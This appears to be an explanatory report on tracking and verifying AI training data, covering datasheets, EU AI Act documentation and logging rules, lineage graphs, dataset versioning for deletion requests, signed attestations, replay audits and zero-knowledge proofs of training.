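Gebru and colleagues advise starting documentation early, but teams often write it once the dataset is finished. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) describes the task as mainly reflective, because the data already exists. Critics object that a document written at that point makes a messy process look orderly. Suppose the bank had planned to use calls from every branch but obtained usable recordings from only two. A datasheet written at the end could accurately describe a dataset from two branches without mentioning that the plan had failed.

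Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, respond with an approach from software engineering, in which a team writes a separate document at each stage:

1. A requirements specification sets out what the data is for and what it must contain, before anyone collects it.
2. A design document explains how the team plans to meet those requirements, and why it chose that plan over the alternatives.
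3. An implementation diary describes what happened during the work, including problems and changes of plan.
4. A testing report compares the finished data with the requirements.
5. A maintenance plan names the people who will correct, update and eventually retire the dataset.

In the bank's case, a reviewer could compare the specification, which called for recordings from every branch, with the diary entry about the missing recordings. The approach therefore suits an investigation better than a single summary does. It also requires far more writing, and many teams on Hugging Face have left even one card empty. The team could still rewrite its diary after a complaint, unless someone outside the team held a copy.

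### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to produce some of this documentation. A provider is the party that develops a system or places it on the market. High-risk systems are those in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring or evaluating a person's creditworthiness. A European BankGPT might therefore count as high-risk if its affordability estimates amounted to evaluating creditworthiness.

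Article 10 covers how the provider manages its training, validation and testing data. The provider must address:

- its design choices, and its assumptions about what the data measures
- how it collected the data and where the data came from, including the original purpose of any personal data
- preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and combining sources
- whether the data is available, sufficient and suitable
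- possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and the measures against them
- gaps that stand in the way of compliance, and how to fill them.

The data must also be relevant to the system's purpose, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents and uses the word "datasheets" for the part about training data. That part must describe the datasets' provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The provider must also describe its validation and testing data and include dated, signed test reports. The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess systems, and Article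 11 does not require the provider to publish it.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that the EU has postponed these rules to 2027–2028. They also cite a study by Kapitsaki that compared 11,682 popular dataset cards with requirements related to Article 10. Only 3.47% described their source data, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Providers who build on public datasets will often have to research the missing facts themselves.

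## Tracking data through storage, processing and training

A datasheet describes a dataset as it was when someone filled in the datasheet. Before a model trains on that dataset, engineers may filter it, merge it with others and sample from it several times. An investigator needs the record of those steps, called the lineage, to find out which models were trained on a particular page. Engineers often store lineage as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, so software can trace it in either direction.

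### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) sets out a standard vocabulary for such graphs, with three kinds of point. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as running a filter. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. When the bank removed names from its call transcripts, the graph could have gained these arrows:

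| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Name-removal run | used | Raw transcripts |
| Clean transcripts | wasGeneratedBy | Name-removal run |
| Clean transcripts | wasDerivedFrom | Raw transcripts |
| Name-removal run | wasAssociatedWith | Data engineer |
| Data engineer | actedOnBehalfOf | The bank |

Each arrow between a file and a run points to whichever came earlier. An investigator can follow the arrows to find a file's origins, or trace them in reverse to find everything made from it.

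When data changes, the graph needs a new entity. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which can count as two entities, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge". If the bank overwrites its transcripts with a corrected set without adding a new entity, models trained before and after the correction will appear to have used the same data.

The standard also warns that an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second being derived from the first. A painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, a filter reads every page in a crawl, but its output is not derived from the pages it discards.

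### Filling the graph from software events

Few teams would keep such a graph up to date by hand. OpenLineage is an open standard that lets data tools report their own activity. OpenLineage's *Object Model* defines a job as a process such as a script, a run as one execution of that job, and a dataset as a collection such as a table or folder. The tool typically sends one event when a run starts and another when it finishes, both with the same run identifier. For example, one of OpenLineage's sample events records that a job called process_taxes finished at 20:52 on 28 December 2020 and wrote a table called unpaid_taxes. If a later run reads that table, the software that receives the events can link the two runs.

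Events can also carry optional details called facets, such as the code version, the dataset version and the number of rows written. The dataset version is especially useful because OpenLineage names a dataset by its location, which stays the same when the contents change. But the tool can report a version only if the storage system assigns one, and an ordinary folder does not. According to OpenLineage's *Facets & Extensibility*, a new facet replaces any earlier one with the same name on the same entity, so a team that needs the history must keep the events as well as the graph.

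Automatic capture can also create false links. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* describes a job that reads a customer table and an order table and writes a separate summary of each. Linking every input to every output would create four links, two of them false. The facet lists the true sources of each output, so an engineer who has to withdraw customer data can keep the order summary unchanged.

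A missing link is more dangerous, because an engineer may wrongly conclude that no model used the data. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, treats an unreadable lineage file as an error so that a damaged record does not produce an empty search result. This does not help with steps that were never recorded, such as someone copying a file to a laptop.

### Fixing a dataset version

A dataset version is a fixed, uniquely identified state of a dataset. Engineers can identify it by hashing its content. Suppose a dataset consists of eight files. A program hashes each file and lists the file names and hashes in a ninth file, called a manifest. The hash of the manifest then identifies the whole dataset.

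If someone changes a single page, the hash of its file changes, and so does the hash of the manifest. The other seven files keep their hashes, so the two versions can share one stored copy of them. An investigator can compare the manifests to see which file changed without opening the data. The manifest must list the files in a fixed order, because listing the same files in another order would change the manifest's hash.

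Version tracking can also record who worked on the data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes LIFEDATA, a system for projects in which people keep labelling new examples as a model learns. LIFEDATA uses Git to track versions of code and DVC to track versions of large data files, and it records who labelled the data alongside the datasets and model checkpoints.

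### A request to delete one page

Suppose a developer crawls 1,000 pages and cleans them in two steps.

| Step | Pages in | Removed | Pages out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language filter | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| Near-duplicate removal | 850 | 50 | 800 (version 1) |

Page 412 is the credit union's mortgage page, and page 731 is a comparison website's copy of it with a different footer. The deduplication step kept page 412 and discarded page 731.

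Three teams then build models. Team A trains on version 1 and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights during training, at steps 100, 200 and 300. Team B merges version 1 with a set of recipes, trains on the result and saves one checkpoint. Team C takes Team A's last checkpoint and fine-tunes it on call transcripts. A request now arrives to delete page 412, and an engineer searches the graph:

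1. An index of pages shows that page 412 is in version 1.
2. Version 1 leads to Team A's training run and to Team B's merged dataset, which leads to Team B's run.
3. The two runs lead to four checkpoints.
4. Team A's last checkpoint leads to Team C's model.

The search returns five sets of weights. Team C's model would be easy to miss because its own training data never included the page. If Team A also recorded the order in which its model trained on the pages, the engineer could see that page 412 first came up at step 140, so the checkpoint from step 100 is unaffected. Team A could then restart from that checkpoint instead of training from scratch.

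Team A also needs a clean dataset. Deleting page 412 from the crawl and running the same code again would not produce one, because page 731 is a near-copy of page 412. The language filter would take in 999 pages and leave 849. With page 412 gone, the duplicate step would keep page 731 and remove only 49 pages, leaving 800. The dataset would still contain the mortgage text, under another address, and checking the page count alone would not reveal this because the count would be the same as before. Blocking page 412's hash would not help either, because page 731 has a different footer and therefore a different hash.

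To prevent this, the duplicate step has to record that it dropped page 731 as a copy of page 412, so that the engineer can remove both. The filter then leaves 848 pages, the duplicate step removes 49, and version 2 has 799. Deleting page 412 directly from version 1 would also give 799 pages, but page 731 would reappear the next time someone rebuilt the dataset from the crawl. A person has to decide whether the request covers a copy on someone else's website, because the graph doesn't contain that information.

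Version 1 still contains the page, so the developer also has to delete or rewrite the old file. The developer can keep the manifest as evidence that the file existed, although nobody can check its hash against the data any more. Privacy law may limit how long the developer can keep the manifest.

The cleaning steps discarded 200 pages. If the provenance graph treats everything a step read as a source of its output, the developer will wrongly tell the owner of a discarded page that five models trained on it. To answer correctly, the developer needs a record of each removed page and the rule that removed it.

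### What a training run has to record

A dataset version shows what data was available to a training run, but not how much of it the run used. *Olmo 3* releases both the source pools and the mixes used in training. The main pool held 9 trillion tokens, while the mix held 5.93 trillion, including some repeated documents. To reconstruct which data was used at each training step, an investigator needs the dataset versions, the mixture weights (the share drawn from each source), the sampling order, the random seeds, and the code and its settings. Checkpoints link points in that sequence to the model's weights at the time.

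The order of training documents need not take much space to record if software can recompute it. In OPEN-1B, the model that Donaghy and colleagues built for auditing, one random generator picks the source of the next document according to the mixture weights, a second shuffles the files within each source, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. All three start from the run's recorded seed, and the last two also use a hash of the source's name. The team avoided Python's built-in hash function because its results can change each time the program starts, which could have changed the order even with the same seed.

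Each training step takes the next stretch of the resulting text, so an auditor can work out which pages each step used. So that training can resume after a crash, the loader saves a small record of how many documents it has taken from each source, how many passes it has made, the state of the source generator and any leftover text. This works only if the data stays the same. Removing page 412 would change the shuffle within its file, so a run resumed partway through that file could repeat some pages and miss others. Team A could avoid this by keeping the old order and skipping the deleted page.

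Processors and graphics chips can also produce different random sequences from the same seed, and Donaghy and colleagues note that this can happen even between chips from the same manufacturer. OPEN-1B calculates each random value directly from the seed and that value's position in the sequence, so the result is the same on every supported machine.

Recovering the data order is a more modest aim than recreating the weights. Repeating a training run seldom produces identical weights, so *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build an open search agent, adopts a looser standard of reproducibility. A complete record, even one signed by the developer, does not prove that a published model came from the run it describes.

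### What open models document

Swiss public research institutions led the development of Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with unusually complete records. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) provides a public list of the training datasets with reproducible versions and licences, along with the data preparation code. The team also published checkpoints from the main training and later stages, so a researcher who notices a change in behaviour can look for the stage at which it appeared.

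Both Apertus 1.5 models, however, continue from the weights of Apertus 1.0, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens. The new release added roughly 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Someone who examined only the new data would miss about four-fifths of the training tokens behind the smaller model and nearly nine-tenths of those behind the larger one. The project applies website opt-outs retroactively to older crawls, but filtering the new data does not remove text from inherited weights. A site that opted out between the two releases could still have influenced Apertus 1.5, just as page 412 influenced Team C's model.

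Olmicro, a set of five small models, is the latest release from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made Olmo 3. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, announces the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. OPEN-1B's published checkpoints are 100 steps apart. Closer checkpoints let a developer who has to remove a page from the training data restart training nearer to the point where the page was first used.

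Outsiders can build on these records. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained another family of models on the Olmo 3 pretraining mix and released 386 full training states, the data order and an index of documents. Anyone can use its code to regenerate the data used in any training step. The licence on the Olmo data permits this kind of redistribution, which would be difficult with a private dataset.

Even well-documented models can have gaps in their records. For OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Ai2 model, the developers tried several data orders in the middle stage of training and named one run as the source of the final model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the published model's hashes did not match those of that run's last checkpoint, which may help explain differences in performance at the start of the next stage. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) found that one released version of Olmo 3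 has no documented step number, so the researchers studying it knew only that it came after step 1,900. Outsiders could find both problems because the files were public, but comparing hashes and checking for blank fields before release would probably have caught them earlier.

### How finely to track

Lineage records take more storage when they track smaller units. The table shows the storage needed at three levels of detail for the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after Olmo 3's duplicate removal, assuming they are stored in 10,000 files. The sizes include one 32-byte hash per unit but no names or links.

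| Level | Storage for hashes | Question it can answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 32 bytes | Which models trained on this collection? | Which part of the collection changed |
| File | 320 kilobytes | Which files differ between two versions? | Which page within a file changed |
| Record (one page) | 310 gigabytes | Which models trained on this page? | Which sentence within the page changed |

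The developer could also store a one-byte code for each of the 252.6 billion pages in the original crawl to record which rule, if any, removed it. These codes would add about 253 gigabytes. A single checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the page-level hashes and removal codes together would take about as much space as four checkpoints, which a developer of large models can afford.

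Storing an eight-byte pointer to the origin of each of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the final mix would take 47 terabytes, about twice as much as the tokens themselves at four bytes each. OPEN-1B instead recomputes the order of the data from the seed and manifests, which takes far less storage.

Large companies may still accept less detail, because they have to connect thousands of systems. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes a lineage system at Meta whose graphs have billions of nodes but deliberately leave out detail below the dataset level. An investigator could use such a graph to find the teams that used version 1, but not the step at which one of them read page 412.

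Database researchers have found ways to reduce the storage and computation needed for finer tracking. *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (2025) describes tools that store provenance links as compact arrays, write only some of them to disk, or capture them only when a later task needs them. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a method that combines the history of each row with details about columns, so it can trace a single value without a separate entry for every value. The paper also cautions against relying on operating system logs, which show that a program read a file but are hard to relate to a step such as duplicate removal.

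Exact replay requires every machine to add numbers in the same fixed order instead of its fastest one, and Donaghy and colleagues accepted some loss of speed in OPEN-1B for this reason. The fixed order is needed only to reproduce the weights exactly. A developer who only wants to know which pages the model was trained on can avoid the slowdown by using a reproducible data loader with ordinary arithmetic.

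A sensible compromise is to use a dataset-level graph across the organisation and keep a page-level index with each dataset version. Engineers would need to search the index only when a request or complaint was about a particular page.

### What teams record in practice

The November 2026 review by Nirujan and colleagues suggests that researchers have studied these early stages much less than running systems. It covers 44 studies of how teams put responsible-AI principles into practice in machine-learning operations, the work of building, releasing and maintaining models. When the review sorts the studies by stage, deployment has 34 entries and data labelling has one. Among the studies that focus on traceability and provenance, no stage has more than two entries and labelling has none. If BankGPT had learned to recommend unsuitable mortgages because someone had marked bad answers as good,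 the investigators would have little research to help them trace the labels.

These counts are approximate. When two reviewers judged full papers for inclusion, their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excluded general data-management research with no clear link to AI, so it misses some relevant database work.

Studies of software projects show a similar gap. Foalem and others, cited by Nirujan and colleagues, examined 85 open-source projects that already used tools for fairness, privacy or explaining models. Developers mostly logged training scores, settings and system performance, and rarely logged fairness measures, privacy settings or results for subgroups. Zampetti and others studied 53,925 open-source repositories and found that simple tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools that manage a whole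 workflow. An experiment tracker may store the settings of a training run without recording how developers prepared the data, so the graph could start at version 1 and omit the filters that produced it.

According to the review, part of the problem is effort, since developers readily adopt tools that help them immediately but resist those that require them to rebuild their workflow. Documentation written separately also goes out of date as the code and data change. DocML, one of the reviewed tools, links documentation to the code in a programming notebook and prompts developers to fill in the documentation as they work.

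## Proving that a record matches the trained model

Suppose the developer from the deletion example publishes the manifest for version 2, the 799 pages left after the mortgage text was removed, and releases a model with it. Anyone can check the manifest's hash against the data. But the manifest isn't linked to the model's weights, so the developer may have trained the model on version 1. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a lie that is harder to detect, in which a developer trains first on privately scraped data and then on the approved dataset, so the approved training did take place.

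The available checks require different amounts of trust in the developer. A signed statement requires full trust, although it makes the developer accountable. If an outsider reruns parts of the training, readers have to trust the developer only about the rest. A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step and keep the data private, but it takes far more computation.

### Signed attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a dataset or model, tied to its hash. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes two sets of claims for a model. The training claims cover the dataset versions and sampling rules, the code, the software environment, the main settings, the type of hardware, and the times and output of the run. The release claims cover what the next user needs to know to load the model safely, such as its file format, any code that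 comes with it, the results of malware scans and the permissions it needs.

The training claims use in-toto, an open format for attestations, which identify a file by its hash and attach claims about it. For BankGPT, one claim might be that the weights with a certain hash came from version 7 of the call transcripts and a certain version of the training code. The team signs the attestation with Sigstore, a free signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. The team therefore doesn't have to guard a secret key for years. Because the attestation contains the hash of the weights, it cannot pass as an attestation about a different file.

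An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components, such as its datasets, base model and software packages. If someone finds a fault in a public dataset, a company can search these inventories for models that list it. The attestation is meant to show that a particular training run produced a particular file. An inventory doesn't show this, and it need not be signed. Tan and colleagues put the release claims in a bill of materials in the standard CycloneDX format and bundle it with scan reports and signatures.

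Before a model enters a trusted environment, a program called a promotion gate goes through these claims:

1. It checks the file format and refuses formats that can run hidden code when someone loads the model.
2. It verifies the signatures and attestations, if there are any.
3. It scans the files and software packages for malware.
4. It can also take in reports from security tools that watched the model load in isolation.

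The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in an unsafe format. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If a test load then makes unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

The paper is a proposal with a testing plan but no results yet. Even if the gate works perfectly, it can only catch a file that doesn't match its statement, an invalid signature or visibly unsafe contents. A developer who trained on version 1 of a dataset and signed a statement naming version 2 would pass, though the signature would count against the developer if evidence of training on version 1 turned up later.

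### Checking a record against the training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how an outside verifier could test the claim itself. The developer hands over the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during the run. The verifier then makes four checks:

1. **Recompute the seed.** The developer must hash every training example, join the hashes to a short number of its own choosing, and hash the result. This gives the seed that sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the verifier can recompute all of them.
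2. **Look for fresh memorisation.** A model usually predicts text better just after training on it. The verifier takes the average prediction error on unseen text and subtracts the error on a training example. If these are 3.3 and 3.1, the score is 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that example.
3. **Measure how far the weights moved** between checkpoints. An unusually large move is suspicious.
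4. **Retrain selected stretches** from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results, allowing for small differences caused by rounding.

With a 1% sample of the data, the seed and memorisation checks cost about 1.3% as much as the original training. Retraining costs extra.

The researchers tested these checks on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters (weights). When they spliced two training runs together, the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. When they made fake checkpoints by blending two real ones, the fakes lacked the expected memorisation.

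Undeclared data was harder to catch. The memorisation check can't find it because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. When the researchers added 50% more text from the same source, or 5% from a collection of code, to one stretch of training, the weights moved unusually far and retraining exposed the difference. But a developer could add less, or leave out some declared text so that the weights moved a normal distance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off).

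In the deletion example, detection depends largely on when the developer decided to lie. If the developer trained on version 1 and only later claimed to have used version 2, the seed computed from version 2 would give the wrong starting weights and data order. If it planned the lie before training, it could compute the seed from version 2 and add page 412 to a single batch, which the tests would probably miss.

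The seed check also needs the whole dataset before training starts, so it does not work for reinforcement learning, where a model produces much of its own data during training. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) examines an alternative for that case, which links the records of a run by their hashes and replays each recorded action in the same environment. A match shows that nobody altered the record and that the environment still responds the same way, but the record could have come from a different training procedure.

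### Replaying steps exactly

Choi and colleagues had to tolerate small differences between the original and the retrained weights, so some cheating could go undetected. Donaghy and colleagues removed that tolerance. They trained OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 chips, and published a hash of its state at every step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes, so even one undeclared page in that step should produce a mismatch. The run had 80,957 steps, too many for one auditor, so the plan is for many people to check a few each.

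Exactness slowed training. A standard optimised setup processed text 5.2 times as fast on the same six servers. Partly because of this slowdown, the team trained OPEN-1B on a tenth of the tokens used for the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B did worse than that model on most benchmarks.

If nobody replays the whole run, the verifier has to choose steps to check that the developer cannot predict. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The provider records a hash at each step, saves regular checkpoints and seals the whole record when training ends. The auditor draws the steps to check only after the record is sealed, so the provider can't fix the records for just those steps.

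Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are false, and the auditor picks s at random. The chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. For ten checks in a run of 200 steps, this gives:

| False steps | Chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.8% |
| 10 | 40.9% |

The actual odds are somewhat better, because each replay starts at the previous checkpoint and also covers the steps in between. With checkpoints every five steps, the chance of covering one of the five false steps in the researchers' test rose to 55%. A provider who needs only one bad batch would still usually escape detection.

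Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false error figure, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth. The provider had reported no movement in the weights at that step, but replaying it gave 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. It stopped before reaching the skipped update. Separate targeted checks caught that fault and the false error figure.

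The system can also concentrate its checks on steps with unusual reported figures. When the number of checks was tuned to the known faults, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the provider had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. It increased audit time by 38% where the provider had skipped updates, because the skipped updates did not stand out in the figures. A provider could also smooth its figures to hide changes.

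The auditor needs matching hardware and software. The arithmetic that makes exact replay possible slowed training of the 7B model by 13–50%. The prototype compares each batch with its recorded hash but doesn't prove that the batch came from the agreed dataset, so a replay can confirm that the training ran correctly even if the provider used the wrong data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay also requires the developer to show someone its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove a training step, software turns the step's arithmetic into equations between polynomials. The developer commits to the hidden values, which, like publishing their hash, prevents the developer from changing them later. It then shows that the equations hold at a randomly chosen point.

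Checking a random point is a strong test because two different polynomials agree at very few points. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once. If a developer passed one line off as the other, a check at one of a billion points, chosen at random, would have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of missing the substitution. Real systems can choose from about 2^255 points, and they mask the hidden values with further random numbers.

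Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply this to fine-tuning:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash for the starting model, one for the training plan and one for the dataset. The dataset hash comes from a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that here covers every example along with its source, licence and preparation.
2. For each batch, the developer proves that every example belongs to that dataset. A public seed can pick the examples, or the choice can stay hidden.
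3. For each step, it proves that the new weights follow from the batch, the old weights and the declared settings.
4. Software combines the step proofs into a single proof for the whole run.
5. The verifier checks that proof against the published hashes.

The system saves work by covering only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the thin matrices are eight numbers wide, so LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead.

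Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16 on a server with several graphics chips. One pass through the main set of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps, or about 15 hours of proving at rank 8 if the proofs run one after another. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in 181 milliseconds. The approximations that make the proof possible raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2–3%.

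These times are hard to judge because the paper does not name the base model or give its size. They look fast next to the earlier systems that *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists. One, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also proves LoRA fine-tuning and reports doing so for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

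If the proof system is sound, a developer can't fine-tune on even one undeclared page without being detected. But the proof doesn't check whether the dataset's labels are true. A developer could commit to Books3 under its false MIT label and then prove, correctly, that every example was labelled with a permissive licence. The proof also starts from the base model, so it doesn't cover what that model had already learned.

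Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove the finished model's error on test texts instead. The developer commits to the model before the auditor picks the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The researchers estimate proving times of 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, by adding up measurements of the separate operations. The method is useful for checking a claim about performance, but a model trained on forbidden data could pass, despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's title.

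### Dataset properties and secure hardware

A regulator may only need to know something about the dataset as a whole. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) considers how a developer could prove to a customer or regulator that, for instance, the share of women in its training data matches an agreed figure. Akgül and colleagues built a system that can prove that a training run stayed within quotas, such as a 5% limit on medical examples, without revealing the examples. Both kinds of proof rely on correct labels. If someone has tagged medical records as general text, a run that exceeded the medical limit could still produce a valid proof that it complied.

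Verifying a calculation with secure hardware takes less computation. The hardware runs a program in an isolated part of a chip and signs a hash of that program with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In *Laminator* (2024), the program computes a property of the dataset, such as its gender ratio, and signs the result together with the dataset's hash. The reader need not trust the developer's arithmetic, but must trust the chip maker and assume that nobody has broken the isolation. Someone still has to show that the model was trained on the dataset with that hash.

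Akgül and colleagues found that running their control software and data sampler in secure hardware added 3–6% to the running time. They kept most of the training arithmetic outside the protected area, so protecting a whole run could add more time.

### What a frontier developer could use now

| Method | Whom the reader still has to trust | A false claim it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation | The developer, completely | "We trained on version 2", signed after training on version 1 |
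| Seed and memorisation checks | The developer, about small amounts of data | "We added nothing", when one batch held a few extra pages |
| Exact replay of random steps | The developer, about steps nobody replayed | The same claim, if the auditor skips that batch |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Whoever labelled the data and trained the base model | "All our data is licensed", based on false labels |
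| Proof of a dataset property | Whoever labelled the data | "Only 5% is medical", when the tags are wrong |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, and whoever supplied the data | "This file came from our own customers" |

Signing is practical at any scale, but frequent hashing can slow training considerably. Hashing added less than 1% to the time for each step in the 7B tests of Xia and colleagues, where LoRA left little to hash, but hashing the full state of OPEN-1B took about six of every 28 seconds. A developer of very large models could reduce this overhead by hashing only its checkpoints.

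Zero-knowledge proofs of full pretraining are impractical. At Kaizen's speed, proving 80,957 steps one after another would take more than two years, and OPEN-1B is about 160 times the size of the model Kaizen proved. A fivefold slowdown would also rule out exact replay for most frontier runs. Memorisation checks need less computation, but the objection in *OVIG* (2026) applies to them: a provider can train on plausible data and still skip work or make small targeted changes without those checks detecting it.

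Combining several of these methods is probably the most realistic option. The developer would publish hashes of its dataset and checkpoints as training proceeds, and an auditor would later rerun randomly chosen stretches of training, accepting small rounding differences. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this work on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the data never leaves it. The combined checks would make large lies risky, though the developer could still hide a few pages. Choi and colleagues only tested models of up to about 1 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows how well the checks would work on a frontier model.

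All these methods concern a file of weights with a particular hash. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives that file and cannot tell from the training proof alone whether the provider is running it.

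## Logging events while a system runs

Most of the evidence about what an AI system does once customers are using it comes from the event log. A provider can know little about this behavior even if it can prove how it trained the model. Recording everything would be expensive and would fill the log with personal data, so designers have to choose which events to record before they know what an investigator will ask.

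### What Article 12 requires

The EU AI Act makes logging compulsory for high-risk systems. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone may have substantially modified it
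- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority, monitor it in operation.

The article leaves the choice of events to the provider, except for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. Suppose cameras at a railway station compare passing faces with a police watchlist. At a minimum, the system must be able to record:

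- when each period of use started and ended
- which reference database it checked, in this case the watchlist
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the results.

With these entries, a man the police wrongly stopped could find out which image triggered the match and who confirmed it. He might not learn why the software confused him with someone else, because the entries don't include the software version, the similarity score or the threshold for a match. The watchlist also needs a version number, since its name alone would not show whether a particular face was on it that day.

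The minimum list covers false alarms better than missed matches. If the cameras fail to recognise a wanted person, the system does not have to keep the image, and without it nobody can examine the mistake later. This gap is reasonable, because filling it would mean storing the faces of everyone who walked through the station.

### The new dates and the unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley explains that the first delay happened mainly because technical standards were late, so companies had no agreed way to show that they complied.

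Cooley notes that a provider that lawfully sold a type of system before the deadline can keep selling that type after the deadline without meeting the new duties, provided the design does not materially change. An employer could therefore still buy a CV-screening system without Article 12 logging in 2028.

Two standards will provide more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging events in AI systems. EN 18229-1, from the European standards body CEN, builds on it and links it to the Act. If the EU cites EN 18229-1 in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers.

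Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that by June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The catalogue entry for EN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave providers six months before the first deadline. EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, is further along. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its Official Journal reference on 19 October 2026.

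The requirements below come from the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 and the May 2026 draft of EN 18229-1, and the final texts may differ.

### Deriving events from risks

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, makes risk the main basis for choosing events. A designer has to decide, with the risks in mind, which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events it should log. For example, a CV-screening system could detect every click a recruiter makes, but only a few clicks affect an applicant.

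The designer can therefore start from the ways in which the system might harm someone and ask what would be visible in the software if that happened. The draft sorts the triggers for logging into three groups: normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. For an invented CV-screening system, the analysis might look like this:

| Possible harm | Event to log | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
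| The software misreads an unusual layout and rejects a qualified applicant | It extracts no text from one of the pages | Operation |
| Applicants from one group are less likely to reach the shortlist | The gap between groups passes a set limit | Automated monitoring |
| The model becomes less accurate as applicants' careers change | New CVs differ markedly from those used in testing | Automated monitoring |
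| Recruiters approve rejections without reading the CV | A recruiter confirms or overrides a rejection | Human intervention |
| A stricter setting excludes people who used to qualify | A manager changes the cut-off score | Human intervention |

The monitoring software cannot detect the event in the second row from individual scores. It has to compare groups, so it needs data on each applicant's group, which a CV may not include. The employer may have to collect this data separately and protect it more strictly than the rest of the log.

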